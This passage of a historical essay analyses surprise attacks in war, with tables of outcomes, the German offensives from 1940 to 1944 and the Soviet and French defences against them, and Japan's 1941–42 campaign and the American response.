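| Germany on the Soviet Union, 1941 | Destroy the Soviet state | No |
| Japan on the United States, 1941 | Conquer South-East Asia and keep it | No |
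| North Korea on South Korea, 1950 | Unify Korea under its own rule | No |
| China on UN forces in Korea, 1950 | Save North Korea, then drive the UN forces out | Partly: saved the North only |
| Israel on Egypt, 1956 | Open the Straits of Tiran, stop raids and weaken Egypt | Partly: opened the straits until 1967 |
| China on India, 1962 | Keep disputed land and stop Indian advances | Yes |
| Israel on Egypt, 1967 | Remove the Egyptian military threat and reopen the straits | Yes |
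| Soviet Union on Czechoslovakia, 1968 | End the Czechoslovak reforms | Yes |
| Egypt and Syria on Israel, 1973 | Recover the Sinai and the Golan Heights | Partly: Egypt regained the Sinai by a later treaty |
| Iraq on Iran, 1980 | Take the Shatt al-Arab waterway and weaken the new regime | No |
| Argentina on the Falkland Islands, 1982 | Take the islands from Britain | No |
| Iraq on Kuwait, 1990 | Annex Kuwait | No |

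Four attackers gained their main aim, three gained part of it and six failed. Some of these verdicts are debatable, since governments rarely have a single aim and often change their aims once the fighting goes well. *Overcoming the Effects of a Surprise Attack* (Laaneste 2020), a thesis by an Estonian officer, classes South Korea in 1950, Egypt in 1956 and Israel in 1973 as victims that recovered, and Egypt in 1967 as one that did not. This fits the table, although the thesis counts the 1973 war as a success for the victim and the table counts it as a partial success for the attackers. Both can be right, because Israel recovered on the battlefield and Egypt got the Sinai back through diplomacy.

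In *Backfire*, Helfstein (2011) compared centrally planned surprise attacks from 1950 to 1990 and found that they usually caught the victim unprepared but rarely achieved the attacker's strategic ends. They did not stop the victim from fighting back or make the wars less deadly, and the most damaging surprises led to particularly bloody wars. One might expect the opposite, since a heavy first blow could leave the victim less able or less willing to resist.

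Ten of Gat's 13 attacks fall in Helfstein's period, and three of those ten achieved their main aim, so "rarely" is perhaps a little too strong. That judgment depends on how long after an attack one assesses the result. Israel removed the immediate Egyptian threat in 1967, but Egypt attacked with a rebuilt army six years later.

Helfstein explains the backfire with prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk. People who have just suffered a loss tend to accept gambles that they would normally refuse. Many would rather take an even chance of losing 100 or nothing than a certain loss of 50. A government that has lost much of its air force in a morning may likewise fight on against poor odds to win back what it had. Another possible explanation is that states save their most damaging surprises for the conflicts that matter most to them, which would have been bloody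 anyway. The threshold rule in Axelrod's models produces that pattern, so the link between damage and bloodshed does not by itself show that surprise made the victims fight harder.

Wirtz offers a simpler reason why surprise wins battles more often than wars. Once the enemy recovers, a weak attacker has to fight the normal war it used surprise to avoid. It often fails to plan for that war because it is captivated by its own opening move. Advisers repeatedly warned Nikita Khrushchev that the American reaction to Soviet missiles in Cuba would cancel whatever he gained by surprise, but he sent the missiles anyway. Military Strategy Magazine suggests that Hamas may have expected Israel to answer its 2023 raid with air strikes, not an invasion of Gaza, because Israel had shown restraint before.

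The six failures in the table fit this explanation well. In each, the attacker ended up fighting an enemy or coalition with more people or more industry than it had. Two of the six, North Korea and Iraq in 1990, had quickly overrun most or all of the country they attacked, but a stronger outsider rescued it. China in 1962 and the Soviet Union in 1968 had the advantage from the start and got what they wanted. Japan in 1904 is the main exception. It beat a larger empire whose main forces were thousands of miles away, and it settled for limited gains.

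### Which cases get counted

If weak states are the ones that gamble on surprise, as Wirtz argues, they may often lose their wars because they are weak, even if surprise helps them. Suppose a weak state would win 10% of its wars without surprise and 30% with it. Surprise would triple its chances, but it would still lose most of the time. Measuring the benefit requires a comparison group of similar states that attacked openly, which neither Gat nor Helfstein has. Whaley comes closer by comparing battles fought at roughly equal odds, but he measures success in operations rather than wars.

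The claim about weak states only partly fits Gat's list. The Soviet Union was far stronger than Czechoslovakia when it invaded in 1968, and Germany believed it was far stronger than the Soviet Union when it attacked in 1941. Wirtz acknowledges that strong states also like to achieve surprise, but says they seldom rely on it entirely. American leaders, for example, hoped the atomic bomb would shock Japan into surrender, but they continued to prepare an invasion in case it did not.

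Gat's perfect record is also hard to interpret because attackers can wait until the victim is unready. If states prepared 30 surprise attacks, called off 17 because the victim seemed alert, and succeeded in the other 13, a list of wars would show a success rate of 100%, although only 43% of the plans worked. Gat replies that it is still astonishing that every decision to go ahead turned out right. That is fair, but it shows that attackers were good at judging when a victim was unready, and it gives no estimate of how often vigilance prevented an attack. He also replies that historians would know of any failed surprise at the start of a war, but this does not cover attacks that never took place.

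The record also depends on what counts as the start of a war. Whaley records the British and French attack on Egypt in 1956 as a deception that failed to achieve surprise, but Gat could reply that the war had already begun when Israel attacked two days earlier. Gat's list also omits Germany's attacks on Norway, Denmark and Yugoslavia. Whaley includes all three, and each began a war with a new opponent.

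Famous cases also distort the counts, because writers on surprise tend to remember battles in which something surprising happened. Skeffington, in *Military Deception in Focus*, tested this with a random sample of 40 historical battles. He found deception in 30–53% of them, whereas earlier estimates had exceeded 80%. Even taking the top of his range, 21 battles out of 40, and allowing for sampling error, the true share could be only as high as about 68%, which is still below the earlier estimates.

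Whaley's figures show how the choice of cases produces the higher number. He found deception in 57 of his 68 strategic cases, or 84%, but that list includes only operations that involved surprise or deception. Adding his tactical examples and the 53 comparison operations lowers the share to 50%, which is within Skeffington's range. Skeffington counted deception, not surprise, so his sample does not correct Gat's figure, but a similar sample of war openings might well lower it.

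### Does surprise get harder to achieve?

The broadest of the three claims in "it works only once" is that victims grow wary and surprise of any kind becomes harder. These counts are most relevant to that claim, and they are mostly evidence against it. Israel surprised Egypt in 1956 and again in 1967. In Korea, American commanders failed to foresee both the North's invasion in June 1950 and China's entry a few months later. Israel built much of its defence around early warning after 1973 but missed the Hamas attack 50 years later. Surprise attacks also continued after the American success in 2022. *Surprise, Surprise* (geopolitic.ro, 2025) lists Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025 among recent surprises.

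Whaley's figures for land warfare even show surprise becoming more common, from 48% of operations in the First World War to 68% in the Second. All of the increase came in operations that also used deception, while the share with surprise alone fell from 22% to 14%. He believed that intelligence was improving faster than secrecy, so attackers increasingly had to mislead an enemy who could see them. His explanation is plausible, but the percentages are weak evidence for it because they depend on how many ordinary battles he included for each war.

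The counts are only indirect evidence for or against the claim that a type of weapon or method loses its advantage. New weapons or tactics played a part in just 28 of Whaley's 108 surprises, while victims were wrong about the place in 72% and about the time in 66%. A rival can study a new weapon and build a counter to it, but an attacker can always choose another place or time. The claim would therefore not apply to most of the surprises Whaley recorded, even if it were true.

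None of these researchers recorded whether the victim had met the trick before, so their data can't test the narrowest claim, that a trick fails when repeated against the same victim. Gat describes one disguise, the military exercise, that attackers used against different victims. The Soviet Union used it to explain its build-up around Czechoslovakia in 1968. Israeli intelligence knew of that precedent and still took Egypt's preparations in 1973 for an exercise, partly because Egypt had held such exercises for years. Russia used the disguise again in 2022. It did not fool the Americans, but if Gat is right that they had an inside source, they saw through it because of that source and not because they had learned from 1968.

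One of Gat's observations does support a limited version of the broad claim. If opening surprises always succeed and later ones only sometimes do, then victims are harder to surprise once they know they are at war. An attacker who needs several surprises would have its best chance with the first and would have to achieve the rest against an enemy already looking for them.

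## The German offensives of 1940 to 1943 and the defences that stopped them

Each year from 1939 to 1943 Germany launched one great land offensive, using much the same method. Tanks supported by aircraft tried to break through on a narrow front and drive deep into the rear to cut off the armies on either side. The first four offensives, against Poland, France and (twice) the Soviet Union, won enormous ground within weeks. The fifth, at Kursk in July 1943, stalled in about a week. The series is a good case for studying whether a method becomes less effective with repeated use, although by 1943 Germany was also short of men and fuel, and its enemies were building far more tanks.

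### What surprised the Allies in May 1940

When Germany attacked in the west on 10 May 1940, it had 141 divisions and 2,445 tanks there. The Allies had 135 divisions and nearly twice as many guns, and the French alone had more than 3,000 tanks. Germany was clearly stronger only in the air.

Shuster (2023), in *Trying Not to Lose It*, blames the defeat on an Allied plan that allowed for only one German course of action. General Maurice Gamelin, the Allied commander, expected the main blow in central Belgium and meant to send his best French and British troops forward to meet it. He revised the plan twice before the attack, pushing the line further east each time. The revisions also committed his reserve, the French Seventh Army near Reims, to a rush into the Netherlands. He left some of his weakest divisions in the centre, opposite the wooded hills of the Ardennes.

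Gamelin's forecast had been roughly right when he made it, because the first German plan, of October 1939, put the main attack in central Belgium. Erich von Manstein, a German staff officer, argued for attacking through the Ardennes instead. The army high command rejected all seven of his memoranda and transferred him, but Hitler heard about the idea and adopted it in February. Germany then moved 20 divisions south to face the Ardennes. French intelligence failed to detect their departure from the Dutch frontier.

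The next surprise was speed. French planners thought an attacker would need at least two weeks to get through the Ardennes and reach the river Meuse. A 1938 exercise by one of their own generals, André-Gaston Prételat, had put the time at 60 hours, and the Germans took 57. The exercise had ended in such a complete French defeat that officers questioned whether to publish the result. The main German force reached the river at Sedan, where the French division consisted mostly of reservists over 30 who had spent their time building bunkers. The division had received 422 mines. One of its lieutenants got 15 days' confinement for ordering firing practice with an anti-tank gun in a quarry.

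General Heinz Guderian's corps arrived at Sedan with nearly 800 tanks but only 141 guns, normally far too few to force a river crossing. Dive bombers made up for the missing artillery. Jennings (2024), in *Maneuver and Breakthrough in 1940 France*, also credits the radios that let German units coordinate on the move and the extra trucks that carried 4,800 tons of supplies with the armoured columns. The French expected the Germans to pause while they brought up heavy guns, but Guderian's men crossed on 13 May, the day after they reached the river. The French planned a counter-attack for that evening but did not start it until the next morning, when German tanks were already across.

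Guderian's superiors worried that his tanks were too far ahead and ordered a halt. He kept going and reported the advance as a "reconnaissance in force". According to Showalter (2017), the Germans were observing, acting and adjusting while the French were still trying to determine what was happening. On the night of 16–17 May, Erwin Rommel's division took about 10,000 prisoners and lost fewer than 100 men. Guderian's tanks reached the Channel on 20 May, trapping the Allied armies that had marched into Belgium.

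### Frieser and May on why it worked

Frieser's *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (1995), first published as the official German history of the 1940 campaign, argues that Germany had not settled on a doctrine of "blitzkrieg", or lightning war, in advance. Germany had prepared for a long war, only about one German division in ten was motorised, and commanders improvised much of the campaign. Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940 Accident or Design* quotes the preface to Frieser's second edition, which says that Guderian's breakout from Sedan, made against the instructions of the army's chief of staff, created a momentum that nobody had calculated beforehand. Richardson's *Fall Gelb & the German Blitzkrieg of 1940* assesses the campaign against American doctrine and similarly finds no major breakthrough in the art of running a campaign.

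In *Strange victory*, May (2000) thinks the German success needs more explaining than the French failure, because the German forces were measurably inferior, even in tanks, and the leading generals considered the attack a long-odds gamble. May attributes the success to intelligence. German intelligence officers worked closely with the planners, and when they played the Allied side in war games they assumed, correctly, that the French and British would hurry into Belgium and react slowly to anything else. French intelligence also collected plenty of good information, but its analysts had little influence on planning, and no senior leader pressed the question of what Germany might do other than what was expected.

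The two accounts fit together fairly well, since May explains how the first attack hit a gap and Frieser explains why it went so far. Both make the surprise look harder to repeat, because it depended on a particular Allied mistake and on a subordinate who disobeyed orders at the right time. Frieser adds that the Germans misread their success, treating the improvisation of 1940 as a repeatable method and planning the 1941 invasion of the Soviet Union around it. They therefore came to rely on the method just after other armies had seen it.

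### The French answer in June 1940

After replacing Gamelin on 19 May, General Maxime Weygand had his troops turn villages and woods along the Somme and Aisne into strongpoints from which they could fire in every direction. They had orders to stay put if tanks drove past. French guns and reserves would then attack the tanks, which would be cut off from their infantry and supplies. Armies had used defence in depth against the German offensives of 1918, and Weygand adapted it for use against tanks within about two weeks of the breakthrough at Sedan.

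Weygand's defence worked better than anything the French had tried in May. One German armoured corps lost about 80 of its 500 vehicles in its first attack, and German casualties rose from roughly 2,500 a day in May to nearly 5,000 a day in June. That increase probably overstates the improvement, because more German infantry divisions were attacking. But Weygand had only about 60 French and two British divisions left to hold a line from the Channel to the Maginot Line, and few tanks behind it. The Germans attacked on 5 June, broke through within days and entered Paris on the 14th. France signed an armistice on 22 June.

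### Soviet collapse and recovery

A year later to the day, about three million German soldiers and 3,400 tanks invaded the Soviet Union. The Soviet government had less excuse than the French for being surprised, because it had seen Germany use the method in two countries. Betts (1982) argues in *Surprise Attack* that such attacks succeed because political leaders disbelieve their warnings. Stalin had ample warning, but he avoided defensive measures that might provoke Germany, hoping to avert the invasion.

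The Soviet army was also badly prepared for defence. According to Glantz (1986), in *Soviet Defensive Tactics at Kursk, July 1943*, Soviet officers had spent the 1930s developing their own theory of deep armoured attack, and only about 20 of the 300 pages in their 1936 field regulations covered defence. Stalin's purges had removed many of the competent commanders. In the summer of 1941, divisions at little more than half strength each held 14 to 20 km of front in a single line 3 to 5 km deep, with three guns and mortars per kilometre. German tanks drove through the gaps. Soviet commanders split their own tank units into small groups and sent them to counter-attack without reconnaissance.

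Stalin refused to let the armies around Kiev retreat until it was too late, and lost some 600,000 men there in September 1941. The Germans captured about as many again west of Moscow in October. But in August Franz Halder, the German army's chief of staff, had already noted in his diary that he had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had now counted 360. The leading German troops got within about 30 km of Moscow before Soviet reserves counter-attacked on 5 December and drove them back 100 km or more.

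Better tactics can explain only a little of this recovery. Glantz finds that Soviet divisions were still holding sectors of up to 24 km in October. In November they narrowed these sectors and began joining separate rifle pits into continuous trenches, which let troops and guns move under cover. These changes helped, but fresh reserves, the cold and German exhaustion at the end of a thousand-kilometre supply line mattered more.

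In 1942 Germany had the strength to attack only in the south. Stalin expected another drive on Moscow and kept his reserves there, so the location of the offensive surprised him when it began on 28 June. But Soviet armies fell back faster than in 1941, and the Germans encircled far fewer men. Historians disagree about how much of the retreat was deliberate, and on 28 July Stalin forbade further retreat without orders. Planned or not, the retreat prevented the mass surrenders on which the German method depended. By November the Soviets had learned to use that method themselves. Their tanks broke through the weak Romanian armies on either side of Stalingrad and surrounded more than 250,000 Axis troops.

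Soviet defences improved much more slowly. By November 1942 they had about 20 guns and mortars per kilometre, but Glantz describes them as shallow and short of anti-tank weapons all that winter. A well-timed German armoured attack could still win a large victory 20 months after the invasion of the Soviet Union. In February and March 1943, Manstein's counter-attack retook Kharkov and routed Soviet forces that had outrun their supplies.

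### Kursk

The front then went quiet for more than three months, longer than the whole French campaign. The front line left a Soviet-held bulge around Kursk that Germany obviously wanted to cut off. Hitler postponed the attack several times, partly to wait for a new tank, the Panther. About 200 took part, and most were out of action within a week, many with mechanical breakdowns. The Soviet command made better use of the delay. Under a directive of November 1942, its General Staff had been collecting reports from the front, working out what had gone wrong and sending corrected instructions to units. New rules for building field defences followed in April 1943.

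At Kursk, a Soviet rifle corps held a zone 15 to 20 km deep, three or four times the depth of a division's defences at Stalingrad, with further belts behind it. Divisions on the main lines of attack held only 6 to 9 km of front each. Anti-tank guns, anti-tank rifles, machine guns and engineers with mines shared strongpoints on the likely tank routes, much as in Weygand's scheme. The Dupuy Institute's *Mines at Kursk I* (2018) counts 170,210 mines in the first two lines of a single Soviet army.

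Mines probably disabled fewer tanks than Soviet reports suggested. Lawrence (2018), in *Mine Effectiveness (Mines at Kursk III)*, estimates that Soviet troops had laid between about 350 and 1,330 mines for each tank that mines disabled on the first day, depending on the German division. Soviet figures in Glantz's notes give about 94 mines per tank for the fields that mobile engineer squads laid north of Kursk on 6 and 7 July. Fields laid in the path of an attack should disable more tanks per mine than fields laid weeks earlier across a whole front, but the difference between these ratios is large enough to suggest that several Soviet units often claimed the same tank. Mines also delayed tanks under fire, which neither ratio measures.

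Germany attacked on 5 July with about 2,700 tanks and assault guns, against 3,300 Soviet ones in the bulge and another 1,600 in reserve. The Soviet command knew the attack was coming, and the Germans were aware of this.

The Germans still broke through the first defensive belt in places. South-east of Belgorod, the 7,854 men of the 78th Guards Rifle Division faced almost 300 tanks on the first day and more than 400 on the second. The division fell apart after two days, having lost perhaps 40% of its men. Behind it the Germans met another division, with four more moving up, whereas their breakthrough at Sedan in France had led into open country.

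In the north, the attackers advanced between 2 and 12 km before they gave up. At Ponyri, a railway station that changed hands repeatedly, one Soviet division had 380 guns in support, more than any other division defending on the eastern front received in the war. In the south, the Germans advanced about 35 km and met the Soviet tank reserves at Prokhorovka on 12 July. The Soviets lost many more tanks than the Germans there, but the Germans did not break through. Hitler called off the offensive the next day, though the defences were not the only reason. The Allies had just landed in Sicily, and a Soviet counter-offensive had started north of the bulge.

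### The Ardennes again, in December 1944

Three months after Kursk, the US War Department circulated translated Soviet accounts of the fighting in *Russian Antitank Tactics* (1943), published in *Tactical and Technical Trends*. These accounts did not help the Allies foresee the next big German offensive, which began on 16 December 1944 and came through the Ardennes, as in 1940.

Whaley includes both attacks among his strategic cases. The Allies again thought the Ardennes was safe for weak or tired units, and about 80,000 Americans there faced some 200,000 Germans. Commanders believed that Germany no longer had the fuel or reserves for a large attack. The Germans kept their preparations off the radio, so the Allied codebreakers, who had helped so much before, gave no clear warning. This case is a problem for the view that the same trick can't work twice, although most of the victims in 1940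 had been French.

The response was very different. General Dwight Eisenhower sent two armoured divisions to the Ardennes on the first evening, and an airborne division reached the road junction of Bastogne within three days. American troops held the northern edge of the breakthrough, which confined the Germans to a few poor roads. General George Patton turned part of his army north and attacked on 22 December. The leading German tanks stopped a few kilometres short of the Meuse on 24 December, nearly out of fuel, and by late January the Allies had regained the lost ground.

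In the Ardennes in 1944, the Germans surprised the Allies with the place and timing of their attack. Their method of exploiting surprise no longer worked, because the Allies had mobile reserves and knew what the Germans aimed to achieve with an armoured breakthrough. This is weaker evidence of learning than Kursk, because the Germans had also counted on capturing fuel and had little protection from Allied aircraft once the weather cleared on 23 December.

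### Learning or attrition?

The table gives approximate figures for each offensive. Casualties include prisoners. The Soviet totals are official ones, which some historians consider too low.

| Offensive | Deepest advance | German casualties | Defenders' casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, May–June 1940 | 300 km in ten days, then most of the country | 156,000 | 2.1 million |
| Soviet Union, June–December 1941 | 1,000 km | 830,000 | 4.5 million |
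| Southern Soviet Union, June–November 1942 | 600 km | Over 200,000 | 1.6 million |
| Kursk, July 1943 | 35 km | 54,000 | 178,000 |
| Ardennes, December 1944–January 1945 | 80 km | 80,000 or more | 80,000 or more |

One explanation for the later German failures is that Germany's opponents learned from earlier attacks. A rival explanation is that Germany lacked the roads, fuel and men to keep advancing. France was small enough to defeat before the tanks wore out, but an advance of the same length in the Soviet Union ended hundreds of kilometres short of any decisive objective. Soviet factories made about 24,000 tanks in 1942, several times the German total. On this second view, Germany would have failed even if Soviet tactics had never improved.

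Distance and lack of fuel explain much of why the German offensives of 1941 and 1942 failed, but not why the Kursk offensive failed in 1943. The Germans had spent months building up supplies for it, and they stopped within a day's drive of their starting line. They had also concentrated their forces, attacking the two sides of a single bulge in the front with almost as many armoured vehicles as they had used along the whole front in June 1941.

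Numerical superiority is harder to rule out as an explanation. Even at Kursk the defenders lost more than three men for each German casualty, as one would expect if they won largely because they had more men to lose. Glantz replies that Soviet numerical superiority was not new. In June 1941 the Soviet Union had over 20,000 tanks, though many were obsolete or awaiting repair, and it lost most of them within months. He concedes that the Soviet command made its advantage larger than before by concentrating forces at Kursk. But the command had learned to concentrate them. Changes to the rifle division are similarly ambiguous. It had about 1,500 fewer men on paper in 1943 than in July 1941, but 48 anti-tank guns instead of 18. The extra guns required more production, and the decision to put them in rifle divisions came from experience.

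To separate the two explanations, a historian could compare battles fought at different dates with similar ratios of men, tanks and guns. If defenders learned, German attackers should gain less ground in the later battles. If attrition was the cause, their gains should depend only on those ratios and on how worn down they were, not on the date. A historian could also compare neighbouring Soviet divisions that adopted the new methods at different times. Neither Glantz nor Frieser made such a comparison.

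Three campaigns suggest that a defender needed both a sound method and enough troops to stop a German offensive, though they differ in too many other ways to settle the matter. In June 1940 the French had a sound method but too few troops, and they lost in under three weeks. In June 1941 the Soviet army had enough troops but no sound method, and it collapsed. At Kursk in 1943 it had both, and it stopped the German attack.

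How long it took to adapt depends on which step one measures. Weygand diagnosed the problem and devised a reasonable counter in about two weeks. The Soviet Union took just over two years, from June 1941 to July 1943, to put a similar counter into general use with enough guns, mines, trained officers and reserves to stop a major offensive early. A better-led army might have been faster, since Soviet planners had seen the method used in Poland and France but did little about it before the invasion.

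Glantz concludes from Kursk that every theory of attack has a suitable defence, which anyone can find with enough thought. The French had thought of one by June 1940, but they lacked the room to lose a first battle on the Soviet scale and keep fighting. France lasted 43 days from the first attack to the armistice. To adapt at the Soviet pace, it would have had to last about 17 times as long.

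## Japan's offensive of 1941–42 and the American response

Japan could not defeat the United States the way Germany had defeated France, because American factories were beyond its reach. Record (2009), in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, puts American industry at ten times the size of Japan's and notes that no Japanese leader proposed an invasion. Japan's leaders hoped to win quickly, dig in and negotiate.

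In July 1941 the United States and Britain cut off most of Japan's oil in response to its advance into southern Indochina. Japan decided to take the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946), which drew on surviving Japanese records and interrogations of senior officers, sets out the plan. The navy would cripple the American Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor. Within three or four months, Japanese forces would occupy everything inside a line from Burma through Java and New Guinea to the Gilbert Islands, then north to the Kuriles. The planners thought the Americans would need 18 months to two years to mount an offensive. They expected that the Americans, facing fortified islands by then, would let Japan keep much of its new territory rather than lose the lives needed to retake it.

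Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto proposed the raid on Pearl Harbor in January 1941. But barely two months before the attack, he predicted that the Americans would not stop fighting while Japan was winning, and that the war would last for years and exhaust Japan.

### What was new on 7 December 1941

The idea of an air raid on Pearl Harbor dated back to at least 1932, when the American carrier *Lexington* simulated one in an exercise (Jones, 2026, *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire*). But senior American officers discounted the danger, partly because the base was far from Japan and the harbour was shallow, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Japanese Forces at Pearl Harbor*.

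Pearl Harbor's shallow water protected ships from ordinary aerial torpedoes, because a torpedo dropped from an aircraft normally plunged more than 100 feet and the harbour averaged 45. According to the National Park Service's *The Pearl Harbor Attack*, the Japanese added wooden fins, altered the arming devices and trained in similar conditions. Cox (2021) writes in *Pearl Harbor, 7 December 1941* that they did not find a fin design that worked until late October 1941. Cox, who directs the U.S. Navy's historical office, considers this discovery the critical fact that Admiral Husband Kimmel, the fleet's commander, did not know. Kimmel expected bombs, which were much less dangerous to a battleship than torpedoes.

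The attack was also new in scale. Japan sent six carriers, with about 350 aircraft in two waves, though it had never practised a strike with all six. No navy had previously used more than two carriers in one operation, according to Osprey Publishing, and the Americans assumed that Japan would operate its carriers singly, as the US Navy did.

Earlier in 1941, Japan had discovered that British listeners in Hong Kong were tracking its carriers by radio. The U.S. Naval Institute (2009) describes how the Japanese navy exploited this. From mid-November, American stations picked up about a dozen transmissions that seemed to come from the carriers. Direction-finders traced the signals to naval bases in Japan, where analysts already expected the carriers to be. Japanese listeners also tracked American patrol flights around Hawaii and found that almost none went north, the direction from which the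 carriers approached.

### Signals and noise

Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, wrote the best-known explanation of the American failure, *Pearl Harbor* (1962). She calls evidence that points to a particular danger a signal, and the mass of evidence that points elsewhere noise. Signals are easy to pick out afterwards, when everyone knows what to look for. In 1941 several agencies held different signals, mixed with many pieces of evidence that suggested a Japanese move south or into Siberia. Secrecy rules also kept some signals from the people who needed them.

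In September 1941 Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report the positions of ships in Pearl Harbor by area. The Americans decoded the request, but it did not stand out because Japan was also collecting detailed reports from Manila and the Panama Canal. Thomas Schelling's foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* attributes the danger to "a poverty of expectations" rather than to a lack of skill in reading signals.

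Historians still disagree about how much warning the signals gave. Cox thinks the decoded diplomatic messages, which Kimmel never received, contained enough to alert him. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's account, none of them mentioned an attack on Hawaii, since Tokyo had not told its own diplomats. Japan's main naval code might have revealed more, but American codebreakers had recovered only about 8% of its code groups. The Naval Institute's view seems stronger, at least about the target. If so, sorting the existing evidence better would have helped only a little, and the Americans needed a new source.

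### What the raid destroyed and what it missed

The attack killed 2,335 American servicemen and 68 civilians, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 066* (2021). It sank or damaged all eight battleships in the harbour and destroyed nearly 200 aircraft. Japan lost 29 aircraft, five midget submarines and 64 men.

Vice Admiral Chuichi Nagumo, who commanded the carriers, reported that within five minutes anti-aircraft fire was heavy enough to cancel the advantage of surprise over the gunners. The first wave lost nine aircraft and the second lost 20. Cox attributes the low losses to poor American guns and dud shells, since another 111 aircraft returned damaged.

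Six of the eight battleships later returned to service. No American carrier was in port: two were delivering aircraft to Midway and Wake, and a third was on the west coast. The Japanese also left the fuel tanks, repair yards and submarine base alone. In a popular story, the strike leader, Mitsuo Fuchida, demands another attack to burn the fuel and Nagumo refuses. Minoru Genda, who helped plan the raid and was aboard the flagship, denied this to the naval writer Norman Polmar, saying that Nagumo had ruled out a further attack long beforehand (Polmar 2017, *Direct from Genda*). Genda also recalled that Nagumo was worried about the missing American carriers. Like the rest of the plan, the omission rested on the expectation, shared by most Japanese leaders, that the war would be too short for fuel and repair yards to matter.

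### Five months of victories

Japanese troops began landing in Malaya at about the time of the Pearl Harbor raid. On 10 December, land-based bombers sank the British battleship *Prince of Wales* and the battle cruiser *Repulse* off the Malayan coast, losing four aircraft. In the Philippines, General Douglas MacArthur's command had about nine hours' warning after the raid, but Japanese airmen still caught its aircraft on the ground and destroyed three-quarters of the fighters and half the bombers, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

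Guam fell on 10 December, Wake on the 23rd and Hong Kong on the 25th. Singapore, Britain's main base in the region, surrendered on 15 February 1942, and the Dutch gave up Java on 8 March. American and Filipino troops held the Bataan peninsula until 9 April and the island of Corregidor until 6 May. Japan conquered the Philippines, Malaya and the East Indies with fewer than 15,000 dead and 381 aircraft lost.

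Surprise explains only the beginning of Japan's run of victories. The Allies kept losing for months after they had stopped being surprised, because they had too little to fight with. They had 1,290 aircraft, most of them obsolete, against Japan's 2,625, and Japanese navy pilots averaged 650 flying hours.

### Coral Sea and Midway

Success led the Japanese planners to push the perimeter further out. By then, American codebreakers were starting to read fragments of the naval code. In May 1942 they learned that troopships were heading for Port Moresby in New Guinea, and two American carriers met the covering force in the Coral Sea. The Americans sank a light carrier and damaged a large one, the *Shokaku*, but lost the *Lexington*. The troopships turned back, which was the first check to the Japanese advance. The *Shokaku* needed repairs and its sister ship had lost too many aircraft, so both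 missed the next operation.

Decoded messages gave the target of that operation as "AF". Joseph Rochefort's codebreakers in Hawaii believed this meant Midway, an American island north-west of Hawaii, but some officers in Washington doubted it. To test this, the garrison on Midway sent an unencoded radio message saying that its water plant had broken down. Soon afterwards a Japanese message reported that AF was short of water.

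Yamamoto hoped to surprise the Americans again. He expected their carriers to be at Pearl Harbor when he struck Midway and planned to destroy them when they came out. On 4 June three of them were already waiting north-east of the island. Together with Midway, they had about 350 aircraft, against some 250 on the four Japanese carriers. American dive bombers wrecked three of the Japanese carriers within minutes and the fourth that afternoon. The Americans lost the *Yorktown*.

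The Americans now clearly had the advantage of surprise, but the Japanese were still better at handling carriers. Cox (2017), in *Carrier Versus Carrier (Us Versus Them)*, notes that they launched 108 aircraft from four ships in seven minutes. The Americans took close to an hour to launch about 90 from two ships, and these flew off in scattered groups. The American torpedo squadrons lost more than 30 of 41 aircraft without scoring a hit. The dive bombers arrived while the Japanese fighters were busy at low level, which was in good part luck. Codebreaking put the American carriers in the right place but did not guarantee victory, and at Coral Sea similar intelligence had produced something close to a draw.

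The next American surprise was the landing on Guadalcanal, in the Solomon Islands, on 7 August. Japanese commanders misjudged its size and sent one battalion, then five more, and whole divisions only when it was too late. About 30,000 Japanese troops landed there. The Survey estimates that 10,000 of them died in the fighting and another 10,000 starved.

### How long each lesson took

The delays below are approximate, since an adaptation rarely reached every ship or squadron at once.

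| Problem | First clear evidence | Effective counter | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel explosions aboard carriers | May 1942 | June 1942 | 4 weeks |
| Unreadable naval code | December 1941 | May 1942 | 5 months |
| The agility of the Zero fighter | December 1941 | Second half of 1942 | 6–12 months |
| Japanese skill in night battles | August 1942 | August 1943 | 12 months |
| Weak direction of fighters by radar | May 1942 | Early 1944 | About 20 months |
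| Faulty submarine torpedoes | December 1941 | October 1943 | 22 months |

Damage control improved fastest. Fuel vapour explosions doomed the *Lexington* at Coral Sea. At Midway, the *Yorktown*'s crew filled her fuel lines with carbon dioxide, which Cox thinks almost certainly prevented similar explosions, although torpedoes later sank her. The crew of the Japanese carrier *Shokaku* saved their ship at Coral Sea and also learned how dangerous fuel lines were, but nobody passed the lesson on to the crews of the four carriers that burned at Midway.

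The Wildcat, the standard American naval fighter, could not out-turn a Zero, but it had armour, self-sealing fuel tanks and a good radio. A few hits could set a Zero on fire. Cox says experienced pilots could make the fight even by working as a team and attacking in single diving passes. John Thach, a squadron commander, had devised one such team tactic before the war after reading an intelligence report on the new Japanese fighter. Two pairs of Wildcats flew side by side and turned towards each other when attacked, so a Zero chasing one pair flew into the other's line of fire. Thach first used the tactic in combat at Midway.

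On the same day, a Zero crash-landed almost intact in the Aleutian Islands. The Americans found it in July and flew it in September. They learned that it rolled slowly at high speed and that its engine cut out if the pilot pushed the nose down sharply, so American pilots now knew how to escape a Zero. The tests came too late to influence the design of the next naval fighter, the Hellcat, which had first flown in June.

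American carriers had radar at Coral Sea, when no Japanese ship did. But officers also had to plot each raid and send fighters to the right height over crowded radio channels, and large attacks overwhelmed them. The navy lost the carrier *Hornet* to such an attack off Santa Cruz in October 1942. Jones traces how slowly the navy fixed these problems, and finds that until 1943 it learned mostly from memos by individual admirals. It issued bulletins on the 1942 battles in March 1943 and a new fleet doctrine that summer. By early 1944, each carrier group had better radios and displays, and control rooms that combined reports into one picture. In *Replacing Battleships with Aircraft Carriers in the Pacific in World War II*, Hone (2013) similarly calls it a myth that existing doctrine let the navy simply replace its lost battleships with carriers.

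Raids remained hard to predict. The Naval History and Heritage Command observes that virtually every carrier strike of the war, by any navy, achieved tactical surprise. That is too sweeping if a few minutes of radar warning is enough to rule out surprise, but the Americans did adapt more by surviving raids than by predicting them.

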